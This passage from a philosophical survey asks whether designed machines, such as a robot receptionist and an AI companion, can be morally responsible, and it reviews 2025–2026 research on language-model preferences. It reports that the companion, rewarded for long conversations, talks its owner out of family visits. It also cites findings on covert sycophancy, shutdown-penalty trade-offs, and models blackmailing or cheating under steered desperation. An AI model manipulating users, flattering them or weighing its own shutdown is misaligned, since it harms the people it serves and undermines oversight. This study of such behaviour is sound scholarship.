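The other difficulty is deciding what the companion's mechanism is. Its makers might have added a separate safety filter that detects any mention of illness and inserts a cautious reply. The changed advice about the sick sister would then come from the filter and would not be evidence about the process that had advised staying at home. Researchers could check this by switching the filter off and running the conversation again. Ishtiyaque Haji offers a more principled way to tell mechanisms apart. He holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, what gives that desire its strength, and the agent's values. To apply this to the companion, researchers would need more evidence than what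 it said in the ten conversations. They would have to find out whether its tendency to prolong conversations was still active when it told the woman to go, but was outweighed by something stronger.

### Making the mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza's second condition is that the agent has made the mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it. The agent must see that its choices affect the world, and accept that other people can fairly resent or appreciate it for those choices. It must also have come to see itself this way by an appropriate route, which excludes deception and brainwashing. Most people take responsibility in this way while growing up, but Beth woke up with values that she had never had a chance to take responsibility for.

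The companion could easily apologise for the lost Saturday and say the advice was its fault. But its makers trained it to play a warm friend, so the apology would be poor evidence that it sees itself as responsible.

Even if the agent really does see itself that way, it is unclear whether training is an appropriate route to that self-view. Training resembles brainwashing in that other people decide what the result should be, but it also resembles growing up in that the learner adjusts to the consequences of what it does. The requirement that the route be appropriate doesn't specify which similarity matters more.

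The same problem arises for human beings. Several critics have argued that manipulators could cause someone to go through the whole process of taking responsibility, and Pereboom says he can adjust his cases so that they do this to Plum. According to Gudmunsen, Fischer responds to the second case by saying that Plum's way of reasoning is his own even though neuroscientists programmed it. If Fischer is right, having makers doesn't by itself prevent the companion from owning its way of reasoning. Fischer has given different verdicts on the first case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2006 he considered Plum responsible in the first three cases but not blameworthy, because of the manipulation. Gudmunsen quotes a later paper in which Fischer says that the mechanism in the first case is not Plum's own. The earlier verdict would be an attractive one to apply to the companion,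 because the companion's advice could then be its own without its deserving blame.

Another objection is that people could escape responsibility by refusing to see themselves as responsible, when that refusal is often part of what we blame them for. The problem would be worse for machines, because a manufacturer could decide whether its companions were responsible by training them to insist that they are only tools or to accept blame for everything.

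### Reviewing and shedding what one was given

Most history-sensitive theories rule out only certain kinds of history, so they need not exclude designed agents. Haji requires that an agent's values be authentic, and gives the example of a child who is sweet only because someone beat sweetness into her. Her upbringing did nothing to help her understand or assess her sweetness, and it held back her ability to develop further. Authentic values come from a process that helps the agent evaluate them and leaves it free not to act on them.

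To satisfy a theory of this kind, a robot would have to be able to review the preferences its makers gave it and shed those it rejected. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could shed its most basic preference. But the theory allows the robot to have a designer. Ernie had one, Diana, and he could shed any of the values that move him to perform the act she planned.

Suppose the companion keeps notes between conversations. It reviews a year of them and finds that the woman cancelled eleven visits, each time after it had mentioned how tired she was. It judges that this has been bad for her, adds an instruction to its notes to speak well of the next trip, and follows that instruction from then on.

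This is some progress towards owning its preferences, but the companion may only have suppressed the old one. If someone deleted the notes and it at once went back to discouraging visits, it would have been like a smoker who avoids shops that sell cigarettes. It would have lost the preference only if the tendency had become much weaker, for instance because it had arranged to be trained further on the conversations in which it encouraged her to go. Few manufacturers would want to give a product that much control over its own training. Doing so would make it easier for the companion to count as responsible, but the company would be less able to predict what the companion would do.

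Courtenage's objection to machines that rewrite their own code also applies to the companion, because it judged its preference by standards that came from its training. But the woman learned most of her standards from other people, so anyone who disqualified only the companion would have to explain why the two cases differ.

### When another agent is the source

Gudmunsen thinks that designed agents can be responsible, but still tries to provide that explanation with a soft-line reply. The reply starts from a theory by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, in which the causal source of an action is whatever has the strongest and most reliable connection with it. When someone decides to go home, the source is normally her decision, because if she had decided otherwise, she would not have gone. If a kidnapper was determined to take her home whatever she decided, the source would be the kidnapper. In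 the same way, Diana is the source of Ernie's act, since she would have adjusted the zygote to get the result she wanted.

Hannah Tierney and David Glick object with the example of a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The driver would be responsible even if the pothole had the strongest connection with the crash. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that an agent lacks autonomy in an action only if the action's source is something another agent did. Under this condition, having parents does not undermine a person's autonomy. Parents decide to have a child, but chance and biology determine the child's genes, and the parents' influence on her later choices is usually limited. Being indoctrinated by a cult from birth may undermine a person's autonomy.

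On Robyn Repko Waller's narrower condition, another agent's involvement reduces someone's blame only if that other agent effectively intended the act. The receptionist's case meets both conditions, because the operator intended it to turn non-members away and wrote a rule that made it do so. Nobody intended the companion to keep the woman from her sister, so Waller's condition gives it no excuse for that. Gudmunsen does not require intention, so the companion has an excuse if its advice came mainly from the makers' decision to reward long conversations. It probably did, because the reward would have led most companions to try to keep people talking, though their methods would have varied with their characters and owners.

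Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but does not have to. A designer could perhaps avoid being the source of a machine's choices by letting the machine evolve. The designer would set up a population of programs that vary, compete and reproduce, and natural selection would shape their drives, as it shaped ours. The designer would still have to avoid determining the outcome through the choice of environment. Gudmunsen is less hopeful about giving a robot desires at random. If the desires are picked at random from a list the designer wrote, the designer is still their source, and desires generated entirely at random would probably not form a coherent agent.

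The weakness of this proposal is that it makes autonomy depend so heavily on whether another agent was involved. Mele imagines that Beth's values change because she passes through a strange electrical field, and he thinks she is no more autonomous than if someone had brainwashed her. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth is autonomous in this case but would not be if someone had arranged the field. Yet in both cases she loses the same values in the same way and has equally little say in the matter. Having someone else to blame may explain why we are readier to excuse Beth when she was manipulated, but it is less clear how a manipulator's involvement could affect whether her choices are her own.

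### Machines made to want their work

Some designers might build a robot whose deepest wish is to serve, rather than just giving it preferences that happen to be useful. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends making such robots, even if they are people with the same moral standing as human beings. He had reached this view in an earlier paper, where he said it went against his expectations.

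Petersen asks readers to imagine a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person to almost any specification. One button makes an ordinary human from ordinary DNA. Another makes a human with an unusual love of mathematics or healthy food. Others make people who most enjoy helping others, or robots whose greatest pleasure is clean laundry. Petersen argues that it is hard to say where pressing the next button becomes wrong. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and a dislike of the smell of sewage, but neither reaction is built into the chemicals themselves. A robot could enjoy running a sewage works as much as people enjoy a good meal.

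Petersen answers the worry about autonomy by comparing an evolved person with a manufactured duplicate. In the distant future, natural selection might produce human beings born with a passion for art or science. It would be odd to call them less free than people are now. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact copy of one of them today. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the evolved person would be free and the copy would not, when they differ only in how they came into existence.

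However, history-sensitive theorists believe exactly this, so the duplicates are unlikely to change their minds. Labradors are a better example for Petersen. Breeders deliberately gave them a love of fetching, but the dog itself clearly wants to fetch. Gudmunsen also counts dogs as designed, though perhaps only as a borderline case. But nobody holds a Labrador responsible for fetching, so the example shows only that a designed desire can belong to an animal in an everyday sense.

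In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, Chomanski (2019) argues that it is wrong to create robots with human-level intelligence and program them to be obedient servants. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Chomanski says the programmers leave such a robot with only one realistic choice of career and ignore its capacity to reason about what to do with its life. This makes the programmers manipulative. But Gudmunsen notes that Chomanski uses a structural theory on which the robot might still be autonomous. The programmers could be manipulative even if it is, just as parents who pushed a child into the family business from birth might have treated her badly even if she grew up to love the work and run the business by her own values.

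In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) goes further and argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy if they have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Bales thinks the same is true of AI systems whose makers gave them a desire to promote the good, and describes them as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". Petersen does not share this objection. Their disagreement therefore extends beyond selfish owners and degrading work to systems designed for an admirable purpose.

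Petersen replies to the charge of lost autonomy that a designed person could still reflect on her desires and resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger. This ability would help make her choices her own on any of the theories above, but it would also make her less useful as a servant, because a laundry robot that could reconsider its love of laundry might one day give it up. The more reliably its makers prevent this, the more it resembles Chomanski's servant with only one career open to it.

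The woman's companion appears to serve her but has a tendency that benefits its manufacturer. If it were a person in Petersen's sense, his argument might show that the manufacturer had not wronged it by making it love long conversations. The manufacturer could still have wronged the woman by selling it to her. If the companion could recognise what it was doing to her and stop, she might have a complaint against it as well.

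## The view that conduct and social role are enough

People routinely decide whom to blame without examining anyone's brain or tracing where their values came from. Some philosophers argue that we can treat machines the same way, and that conduct or social role can be enough for agency, or even responsibility, whatever goes on inside the machine. The weakest of their claims is that a machine can do evil without being to blame for it, and the strongest is that a robot that reliably follows moral rules is a responsible member of the moral community.

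### Evil without blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a "mind-less morality" that sets aside free will, emotions and mental states. They argued that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that someone chooses to describe. A guest's description of the receptionist covers what it says and how it moves, while an engineer's also covers its code. At a given level, an agent has three properties:

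- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The receptionist is interactive, since it switches from waiting to greeting when the man walks in. It is also autonomous in this very weak sense if it dims its own screen after ten quiet minutes. But to an engineer it is not adaptable, because its rule about the last room stays the same however many people it turns away. To a regular guest, it might seem to have changed its ways if it gave him a room on Monday, when six were empty, and refused him one on Tuesday, when only one was. The receptionist could therefore be an agent at his level of description but not at the engineer's.

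*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference between the user's view and the designer's view to argue against Floridi and Sanders. It supposes that each artificial agent is controlled by a table, which the agent may or may not be able to modify. From the designer's view, an agent that cannot modify its table differs from a human being. It is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. This seems right about the receptionist, whose rule is a table it cannot modify.

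The companion is a less clear case. The woman may notice that it used to encourage her trips and started to discourage them after a tiring one, which looks to her like a new rule. An engineer might find that the model had not changed and only the stored record of past conversations had grown. This is a change of rule, rather than just a change of state, only if the engineer counts the record as part of the rules. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, which criticises all three criteria, says that moral agents on this account are essentially systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the companion really did something to her, since the answer shouldn't depend on how much of its code she has seen.

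Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold on the features used to describe it, and evil if any action violates that threshold. Suppose the threshold for a receptionist is zero false statements. A machine that told 10,000 guests the truth and lied to one would be evil, but so would any human clerk who had ever told a white lie. The definition is too strict for judging character, though it could help people decide when to investigate a machine's behaviour. Someone must also choose the threshold, and the hotel might prefer one based on the number of complaints.

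Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, quotes Floridi and Sanders as saying that artificial agents can be "morally accountable as sources of good and evil", although they are not responsible. "Accountable" here means only that the good or evil came from the agent, and "evil" does not imply blame. Accountability in Shoemaker's sense is different because it involves blame or sanctions that are fitting.

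One can say this much without calling machines agents. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications. The receptionist and the operator's policy would both be moral factors in the man's night. This change of terms loses little, because Floridi and Sanders had already separated agency from blame.

### Robots with responsibilities to others

Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more of a robot and attributes more to it. He objects to the usual model of technology, in which a user uses a tool on a victim and only the user is to blame. Guide dogs don't fit this model, because people breed and train them for human purposes but praise the dog as well as the trainer. Sullins thinks the programmers of an autonomous robot are somewhat like parents, who influence their child's actions but are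 not the only cause of them.

He sets three requirements. The robot must be autonomous in the engineering sense, which excludes machines that a person steers from a distance. Its behaviour must be complex enough that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The behaviour must also make sense only if people assume that the robot has a responsibility to someone, as with a robot nurse that acts as if it believes it has a duty to its patients. These intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent. He counts a robot that meets all three as a moral agent with rights and responsibilities, even if it is not a person.

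Sullins does not require free will for agency. Selmer Bringsjord had argued against robot agency using the example of PERI, a robot that could hold on to a globe, representing a good act, or drop it, representing a bad one. PERI's program determined which it did, and adding a random element would not have made the choice freer. Sullins replied that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry also program people, so the same argument would rule out human agency.

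The receptionist has a job, and nobody controls it at night. But one line of code fully explains why it refused the man, so we don't need to assume that it intended anything or had a duty to anyone. The companion's behaviour is complex enough that its makers may have to explain it in terms of intentions. However, a carer with a sense of duty to the woman would sometimes encourage her to go out, even though it ended the conversation. If the companion hardly ever does so, the aim of prolonging conversations explains its conduct better than a sense of duty does.

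We blame a nurse for neglecting his patients because he has duties to them, whether or not he fulfils those duties. This is a problem for Sullins, who infers a robot's responsibilities from its dutiful behaviour. On his view, a robot that always neglected its patients would not be a moral agent at all. Sullins could say that the job itself creates the duty, but then a hospital could turn any machine into a moral agent by giving it a job.

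### Participants and objects

Strawson approached responsibility through people's feelings about one another. If someone treads on a man's hand, it may hurt just as much whether she did it by accident or out of contempt, but he will normally resent it only if it was out of contempt. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, because they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show. Someone who takes the participant attitude towards another person is open to these feelings about her and treats her as someone to reason with, while someone who takes the objective attitude sees her as a case to understand, manage or treat. People can take the objective attitude for a while even towards an ordinary adult, for instance to escape the strain of a difficult relationship.

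The woman could treat her companion as a participant, arguing with it about Saturday and feeling hurt by what it had said. She could also treat it as an object and change its settings to limit it to half an hour each evening. Since both responses are open to her, the question is whether the participant attitude could ever be fitting.

Coeckelbergh relies on appearances here, as he does for emotions, since even a jury has to judge a defendant's intentions without access to his mind. He proposes the terms virtual agency and virtual responsibility for what we ascribe to another being because of how it appears when we interact with it. To be justified, an ascription should be in proportion to the features the being displays, and careful attention to what happened can correct a hasty impression. Virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame and punishment, and for these it would be enough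 that a robot looked unhappy when scolded. But Coeckelbergh doubts that virtual punishment would be worthwhile. It could satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he thinks it would probably make society less humane.

Coeckelbergh wrote in 2009 that the robots of the time did not appear to be moral agents, so people should blame the users and designers. The receptionist probably still belongs with those robots, but the companion may not, since it can discuss its motives and apologise. Coeckelbergh also points out that designers can give a robot whatever "mask" they like, which is a serious problem for his view. A manufacturer could design a companion to seem deeply remorseful so that customers would see it as the culprit, and virtual responsibility gives customers little basis for resisting that impression.

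### Reliable rule-following

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that some robots could be morally responsible in the ordinary sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent is a fitting target of practices such as praise and blame.
2. Judging by how these practices actually work, all they require of an agent is the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms.
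3. A robot that reliably followed the moral rules of its role would have that capacity.
4. So such a robot would be a morally responsible agent.

The first premise comes from Strawson, and Gogoshin argues mainly for the second. In one example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it when he finds out. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, but the resentment gives the man a separate reason to keep his promises, which is to avoid disapproval. People also seldom ask why someone did the right thing, so a man who helps a stranger only to impress bystanders may get as much praise as one who helps out of kindness. Gogoshin concludes that by praising and blaming, people are "programming one another" to follow rules.

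Gogoshin regards acting for moral reasons themselves as a higher achievement, called moral autonomy. Robots lack it, and perhaps so do many people whom everyone treats as responsible. Gogoshin does not claim to know whether engineers can program moral norms into machines, but finds some grounds for optimism in self-driving cars and other machines that already operate fairly reliably in morally significant situations.

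The weak point is the second premise. People have to infer motives from behaviour, but they may still care about the motives themselves. Similarly, a doctor may diagnose an infection from a fever, but she wants to cure the infection. Someone who learned that his helper had only wanted to impress bystanders would probably feel less grateful. Strawson thought that resentment responds to ill will or indifference, so Gogoshin is revising Strawson's account, not just applying it to robots. Gogoshin accepts that people value good motives but says that their practices aren't a reliable way to detect them.

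The argument also has the surprising result that the receptionist isn't responsible, because the rule it reliably follows makes it mislead people. Nor is the companion responsible if it discourages most visits, since it then doesn't reliably behave well either. But a better companion that had supported its owner's friendships for years, and then talked her out of one visit, would be responsible for that lapse. The argument therefore exempts the machines that behave worst. Gogoshin accepts the same result for people, holding that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires. Yet most of us think we should blame a habitual bully.

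According to Gogoshin's summary, Daniel Tigard (2021) uses Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility to reach a more limited conclusion. Each sense depends on a different feature of the agent, so a machine with only one of them can still be responsible in the corresponding sense. For example, the companion's advice might be attributable to it because the advice expresses a settled tendency, even if the companion is not accountable, since it has no regard for the woman. Gogoshin objects that this would give such machines only a restricted status, and argues that a robot that reliably followed moral rules would pass the threshold for responsible agency. Tigard's conclusion is easier to defend because it requires less of the machine. But it still requires the tendency to count as the machine's character, and the structural and history-sensitive theories disagree about whether it does.

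### Asking, correcting, retraining and removing

Even if a machine could be responsible in any of these senses, people would still need a way to hold it responsible. The woman could begin by asking the companion why it advised her to stay at home, which would treat it as answerable. An answer that cited her tiredness would count only if the companion would have advised her differently after a restful visit.

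She could also correct the companion by telling it that her sister matters to her and that it must stop discouraging her from visiting. This demand is a minimal form of holding the companion accountable. It also tests answerability, because a machine that understood her complaint would start to encourage visits to her friends as well.

Retraining fits best with attributability, because it makes sense only if the fault lies in a lasting tendency of the machine rather than in a single unlucky reply. Gogoshin suggests that engineers could build robots that learn directly from people's negative reactions, so that being angry with a robot would help reform it.

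How well this works depends on how many owners get angry. In the earlier example, the companion earned 20 points for asking an owner to stay in and 5 for encouraging a visit. Suppose the manufacturer now subtracts 40 points whenever an owner reacts angrily to being asked to stay. If one owner in ten gets angry, the request still earns 20 − 4 = 16 points on average. More than 37.5% of owners would have to get angry before encouraging the visit earned more. But owners who think staying in was their own idea won't get angry, and a skilful companion will have many owners like that.

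The hotel could also take the robot receptionist off the desk. This response comes closest to holding the robot accountable, because withdrawing a role is a sanction. But Sparrow's point about punishment applies here too, because the robot loses nothing that it could value. Removing it protects future guests and may show the man that the hotel takes his complaint seriously, but removing a faulty lock could serve the same purposes.

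### Whether correction is blame

These responses look more like maintenance than blame. Himma would agree, since he reserves censure for conscious beings. Strawson's own distinction also supports this view, since training someone belongs to the objective attitude. Even Gogoshin says that we don't regard mature people as fitting targets of behavioural management. Gogoshin also concedes that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum", because a robot cannot feel guilty and so cannot be forgiven.

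Gogoshin replies that a robot could be responsible even if actively blaming it were never appropriate, drawing on Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being an appropriate target of active blame. This distinction does exist among people. It may be inappropriate for a stranger to reproach a man for forgetting his wife's birthday, even though he is at fault, but his wife can reproach him. If nobody could ever appropriately reproach a robot, however, it is hard to see what calling it blameworthy would add.

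Gogoshin also points out that human wrongdoers often can't give their victims what they need either, for example because of addiction or a mental disorder. Society needs "alternative accountability structures" that provide redress on their behalf, and these could deal with robots too. The man might then get a bed for the night and an apology from a fund that hotels pay into. This would help him, but it would help just as much if the robot were not responsible for anything.

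### Thermostats and guide dogs

If conduct is enough, even very simple things might qualify as moral agents. An ordinary thermostat fails Floridi and Sanders's test because it can't change its own rules. But one that learns when a household gets up and adjusts its schedule seems to have all three properties they require. If it let an elderly man's bedroom fall below a safe temperature, it would be evil by their definition. They can accept this because they don't blame the thermostat, and they already count animals and organisations as possible moral agents.

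Anyone who also attributes responsibility cannot give this reply. A good guide dog reliably does what its role requires, so Gogoshin's argument seems to imply that it is a responsible agent. Gogoshin could say that a dog follows too few moral norms, but a robot that only worked at a reception desk might not follow many more. Sullins says that a good guide dog deserves moral praise and may even have "some meagre moral responsibilities".

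Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, questions Sullins's comparison between dogs and machines. Sullins praises the dog partly because animals have their own wants and states of wellbeing. A robot may have neither. If so, the comparison supports only his less controversial reason, that a thing which performs its function well shares in the value of what it helps people do, and this reason would also justify some praise for a reliable white cane.

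### Whether the practices could be mistaken

Courts in medieval Europe put pigs on trial for killing children, and few people now think the trials made the pigs responsible. An established practice of blaming machines could be just as mistaken. Coeckelbergh could reply that people should have looked more closely at how pigs behave, but his method can only replace one appearance with a better one. If closer attention made a machine seem more like a moral agent, he would have no further test to apply.

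Gogoshin also has an argument that does not rest simply on existing practice. It uses a minimal idea of morality, taken from another of Strawson's essays, as a set of rules that people must generally observe for a society to exist. A robot that observed these rules would support social cooperation much as a person does, regardless of what anyone felt about it. Those who want more from a member of the moral community can add another condition, such as the ability to feel. The argument answers the charge of relying on mistaken practices, but allowing further conditions weakens it somewhat, because critics such as Véliz want to add exactly that one.

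Our practices of holding others responsible can also count against robot responsibility. Gogoshin expects that if a robot killed many people, we would hold the humans behind it responsible and might see no purpose in blaming the robot. If practices are our best evidence of what responsibility is, this reaction is part of that evidence.

### Responsibility shared within a system

Some recent work treats responsibility as a matter of how people organise a system. In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025) describe moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and technology, distributed among human and artificial agents. They think this is necessary partly because AI systems may work too fast, and at too large a scale, for people to supervise. They give the example of a design by Basti and Vitiello in which an AI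 system learns ethical guidelines and assesses its decisions using deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. An AI receptionist with this design might reason that it must not mislead guests, that telling a particular guest "we are full" would mislead them, and that it must therefore say something else.

Christian List, whose earlier account Gogoshin also discusses, does look for responsible agents, but he too relies on how a system is organised. List holds that an artificial system could be responsible if it could make moral judgments about its options and act on them, get the information it needed, and control its choice. A company can meet the moral judgment condition through an ethics committee or a compliance department. The companion's manufacturer could similarly add a second program that checked each reply and blocked any that discouraged the owner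 from seeing other people. List thinks it is an empirical question whether any particular system meets his conditions. In his view, current systems would not be owed the full protections people have, because they lack consciousness.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. But it also describes present AI agents as severely lacking in moral decision-making ability, and suggests that people may never choose to leave moral decisions to fully autonomous agents. Under this approach, the hotel might give the receptionist the job of reporting the number of rooms accurately and have it refer anyone who would otherwise have no bed to a manager on call. The companion's manufacturer would realize that no one had the job of checking whether owners were seeing less of their families.

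Distributed accounts are useful for finding a missing safeguard, but giving a machine a role is different from making it open to blame. A smoke alarm is responsible for waking a household in the sense that this is its job. If it fails, the family may blame whoever made it or forgot to change the battery, but not the alarm. Distributed accounts can justify giving a machine more jobs as it becomes more reliable. Showing that it also deserves a share of the blame when it does one badly requires a further argument, such as List's conditions or Gogoshin's claim about our practices.

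## Do present machines have preferences and respond to reasons?

The positions depend on different facts about a machine. On Frankfurt's theory, the companion would need fairly stable desires, and further desires about which of those to act on. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the process behind its advice responds to reasons, and Hakli and Mäkelä would ask whether it could ever give up its most basic preference. To be answerable, it would have to give explanations that match what actually led it to act. Gogoshin requires that it reliably behave well, and Véliz requires that it be able to feel. Bryson could accept almost any finding about the machine, since she thinks people chose its motivations.

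An engineer can read the receptionist's rule, but researchers would have to test the companion to find out what it prefers. Most of the relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested language models, which now run many companion machines.

### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

Suppose researchers ask the companion what it would prefer its owner to do on Saturday. The options are finishing the story, taking a walk and visiting her sister, and the researchers ask about two at a time. If the companion prefers the story to the walk, the walk to the visit, and the story to the visit, its answers fit a ranking. If it gives the same first two answers but prefers the visit to the story, its answers are circular and no ranking fits them. Three questions with two possible answers each allow 8 sets of answers, 2 of which are circular, so a machine that answered at random would give circular answers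 25% of the time.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put questions like these to 23 language models, using 500 possible outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, the probability of a circular set of answers was below 1%.

They also gave each outcome x a utility, a number that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

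P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the story has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and the visit has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8, the companion chooses the story with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time. The larger the model, the more accurately such utilities predicted its choices.

Some of the results look like sensitivity to reasons. Larger models tended to value a situation by its likely outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

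Mazeika and colleagues also estimated a model's utilities from its internal activity. This should interest realists about the mind, who think beliefs and desires must be real internal states. However, a model can contain information that plays no part in its choices.

However, the models only said what they preferred, and nothing happened as a result. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore choose the story and the visit equally often and look indifferent rather than confused.

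*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models changed their choices when the options were reordered or relabelled from a and b to x and y. The paper takes a changed choice as a sign that the model is responding to the form of the question rather than expressing a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested cultural values and found that the preferences of leading models were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed.

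Combining the answers is a fair way to find out whether a model has a preference apart from its bias. But the woman hears the companion's advice only once. If that advice depended on whether she mentioned the story or her sister first, the companion was not responding to a reason.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that inconsistent choices can come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose the companion uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

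- story, walk, visit
- walk, visit, story
- visit, story, walk

It will then prefer the story to the walk two times in three, the walk to the visit two times in three, and the visit to the story two times in three. Each ranking is consistent, but its choices overall are circular, as can happen when a group of people votes.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four tasks: judging which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 40% of the time, it falls short by 30 percentage points. In nearly every case, the average shortfall was too large for a single ranking with random noise to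 explain. Significant inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can fall short in this way without giving circular answers, and the seven models were fairly small. In the runaway-car task, the effective number of rankings varied from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models. Some clearly reflect confusion rather than values, since DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third for population in two rankings and 41st in another.

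If the companion works like this, its advice to stay at home may still be attributable to it, because discouraging visits in two replies out of three is a lasting tendency. Frankfurt's later theory requires that the companion wholeheartedly wanted the woman to stay in, which would be harder to say.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose one of two questions and then answered it. Models strongly preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of thing they write when free to write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome.

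The researchers measured these preferences on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A high chance of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points. With that gap, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one likely to have an unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", and a test that examined only a model's answers would miss it.

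Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium and made more consistent choices. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for tedious work, so their makers probably did not intend the aversion.

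The study has some weaknesses. Several models had a large bias towards one position, which the researchers removed statistically, and the models that labelled the questions agreed only moderately with one another. Having to answer a dull question is also at most a minor drawback for a model.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) described larger stakes to models. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but was told that choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as deletion or shutdown, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 would earn it free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at each level. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only 5 showed what the researchers considered a meaningfully coherent preference.

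This is weak evidence that the models had no preferences about shutdown. They were told that their goal was to maximise points, so a model that always chose 3 may simply have been following instructions. It may also have treated the penalty as part of a game, since no one was really going to shut it down.

### How firmly a character holds

The companion's character would be a poor source for its choices if it changed during a long conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three language models as they played 275 characters. The main difference between the characters was how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. In simulated long conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was programming, but drifted away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or concerned the model's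 own nature. Emotional disclosures by the user were among the causes of this drift.

This is worrying for companion machines, because owners often confide in them. But another language model played the user, and the character that drifted was the standard assistant. A companion given extra training to be a particular friend might stay in character better, or drift in a different direction.

### Whether models can report their own states

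The companion can be answerable for its advice only if it has some access to what produced the advice. According to Mazeika and colleagues, a model's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, although it might deny this if asked directly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), researchers inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

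Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At best, the company's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

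Lindsey also put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident, but they were more likely to accept it as their own if he had added the matching concept to their earlier internal activity. Their answers therefore depended on their internal states as well as the visible text. But the experiment also shows that a model can claim an intention that someone else planted.

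A companion with this much self-knowledge might occasionally notice that it was trying to prolong a conversation. Its owner still couldn't rely on its explanation, because it would probably miss most such states.

### States that work like emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to 171 emotion words. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion and recorded its internal activity. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect.

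These states serve some of the functions that emotions serve in people, so they go beyond the receptionist's apologetic voice. But language models learn from human writing, in which desperate people often take extreme measures. A pattern learned from such writing could change a model's behaviour in the same way whether or not the model felt anything. The patterns also tended to follow whatever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, including a fictional character's, so they are not much like a lasting attachment to an owner.

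### What warmth training does to accuracy

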